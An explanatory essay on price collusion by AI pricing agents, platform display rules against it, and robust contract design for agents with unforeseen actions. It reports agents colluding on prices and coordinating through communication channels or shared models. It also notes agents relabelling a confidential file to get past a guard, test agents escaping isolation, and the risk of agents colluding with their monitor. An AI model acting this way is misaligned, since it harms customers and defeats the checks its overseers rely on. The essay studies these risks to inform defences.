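The agents' notes suggest a concern about starting a price war. To test whether this concern affected their prices, the researchers reset past runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopolist's markup over cost. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

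When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly changed, although in theory agents that care less about the future should collude less. A newer model, GPT-5.2, still charged 1.79 on average in February 2026, so collusion was not limited to early models.

These markets had only two firms, which usually makes collusion easier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four firms, using the cheapest current model from each of four providers with as little reasoning as possible. The one-round equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four firms charge the monopoly price, one of them can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for a round by cutting its price to 1.50. But if the others then return to equilibrium prices, it earns about 0.12 less in every later round than it would have at the monopoly price, so two such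 rounds cost it more than it gained from the cut.

Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of models. The middle column below gives how much of the extra profit from a monopoly the firms captured when all four used the same model:

| Model | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Rank by profit in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 2 |
| Gemini | 72% | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1 |
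| GPT | None | 4 |

The GPT firms didn't compete either. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where they lost too many customers.

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, a result that agrees with the market study *Institutional AI*. The exception was the market with one firm of each model, which was less collusive than the average single-model market.

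In the mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Lee points out that this matters for liability. If a platform fined the firm that raised the price, it would fine one that gained little and miss the firms that gained most.

Agents on a real platform may have better ways to coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used the available communication channels to collude. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research questions, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that AI agents may be able to show each other some of their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible. AISI also asks how to stop agents from colluding with the AI system that monitors them.

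The platform may not be neutral either. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Fines set by the platform would do little to stop that kind of collusion.

### Display rules that keep prices down

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, which is hard to prove when software has learned to keep prices high. A platform can act without proving an agreement. It can impose automatic fines, as in the governance-graph experiment, or make high prices unprofitable by choosing which sellers its customers see.

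Earlier researchers designed rules that reduce collusion by showing only the cheapest seller, but these leave customers with only one product. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, instead trained a rule that shows every seller whose price is below a threshold. The threshold is fixed in the simpler version and depends on the sellers' current prices in the other.

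The two simulated sellers learned by trial and error. In each training episode, they had 50,000 steps to adapt to the platform's current rule. The researchers then scored the rule by how much customers benefited over the next 30 steps, and used the score to improve the rule. Training took 18 hours on one processor core.

Under the trained rules, the platform showed both sellers and they charged the lowest prices that covered their costs, so customers gained almost as much as possible, and much more than under the earlier rules. The method also worked when the platform saw only the sellers' prices and not their internal learning data, as a real platform would. Training the platform and the sellers side by side, with a score at every step, did no better than the best of the earlier rules.

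But how well the rules worked depended heavily on the sellers' costs. Brero and colleagues trained them with a cost of 1 and then tested them with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. With the fixed threshold, the platform rejected every price the sellers could afford to charge, so customers could buy nothing. The researchers then retrained the rules with random prices in 40% of the scoring steps. After retraining, the price-dependent rule worked much better at higher costs and still reduced collusion at the original cost, but the fixed threshold continued to fail.

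A tolerant rule gives sellers a new way to manipulate it. If the platform treats high prices as evidence of high costs, sellers that keep prices high for long enough may cause it to raise the threshold. The experiment had only two sellers with five possible prices, so it doesn't show whether the rules would restrain language models that can recognise what the platform is doing.

### Actions the designer did not foresee

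The defences above assume that the designer knows what agents can do. But agents may find actions the designer didn't foresee, as the planners did when they relabelled a confidential file to get past a guard. AISI expects more capable models to have abilities that nobody anticipates, and asks how well safety mechanisms work when an agent has unknown actions.

Economists call the search for rules that work despite such gaps *robust mechanism design*. The designer compares rules by their worst result across everything the agent might be able to do. AISI cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll showing that when a designer doesn't know all of an agent's possible actions, the contract with the best worst-case result is linear, meaning it pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces.

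Suppose the designer knows of one action an agent can take, which costs the agent 25 and produces output worth 100. Under a contract that pays the agent half of the output, the agent receives 50 and keeps 25 after its cost. The agent may also have actions the designer doesn't know about, but it will choose one only if it keeps at least 25, so its payment must be at least 25. The designer gets the other half of the output, so it also gets at least 25, whichever action the agent chooses.

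If the designer were sure that the agent had no other actions, it could pay slightly more than a quarter of the output and keep almost 75, compared with 50 under the equal split. But the smaller share would leave the agent with almost nothing from the known action, so the agent might switch to a low-cost action that produces almost nothing for the designer. In this example, a share of one half gives the designer a higher guarantee than any other fixed share.

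Carroll's result also assumes that no action can severely harm the designer. This rules out actions such as corporate sabotage, AISI's example, which AISI doesn't want to exclude for AI agents. Suppose an agent finds a way to produce 60 at no cost to itself, but doing so causes a security breach that costs the designer 1,000. The agent chooses this action because it receives 30 instead of keeping 25, and the designer loses 970 overall.

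No sharing rule can prevent this if the damage doesn't reduce the agent's payment. The designer has to limit what the agent can do, which also makes the agent less useful. Suppose an isolated computing environment limits the damage to 10 but reduces the output of the known action from 100 to 90. Under the equal split, the agent now keeps 20 from the known action, so the designer is guaranteed 20 − 10 = 10. This is less than half of the original 25, but the designer would get nothing without the agent.

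According to AISI, the best trade-off between the probability of harm and a model's usefulness is an open question. The guarantee also depends on the isolation working, and in July 2026 OpenAI's test agents got around their isolation.

### Many agents, few operators

A larger population protects the designer from manipulation by individual agents. In the two-round pricing example, one agent's refusal changes the price by 0.0005 when there are a thousand agents and by 0.0000005 when there are a million. Strategy-proofness in the large depends on the same effect. But an operator that runs 60% of the agents can still lower the price by 0.3, however large the population is.

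Operators may benefit from copies they don't own. If every agent refused in the first round, each would gain 0.35 instead of 0.1. Independent agents can't sustain this, because each does better by buying while the others refuse. But if 60% of the agents run on the same model, and that model refuses whenever it expects its copies to refuse, the price falls as it would under a single operator. The operators don't need to communicate or know about one another, and checking who owns each account wouldn't reveal the coordination.

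A platform would therefore have to identify who runs the agents and also measure how similarly they behave. Another of AISI's open questions is how to define independence between AI models precisely enough for a safety measure to rely on it.
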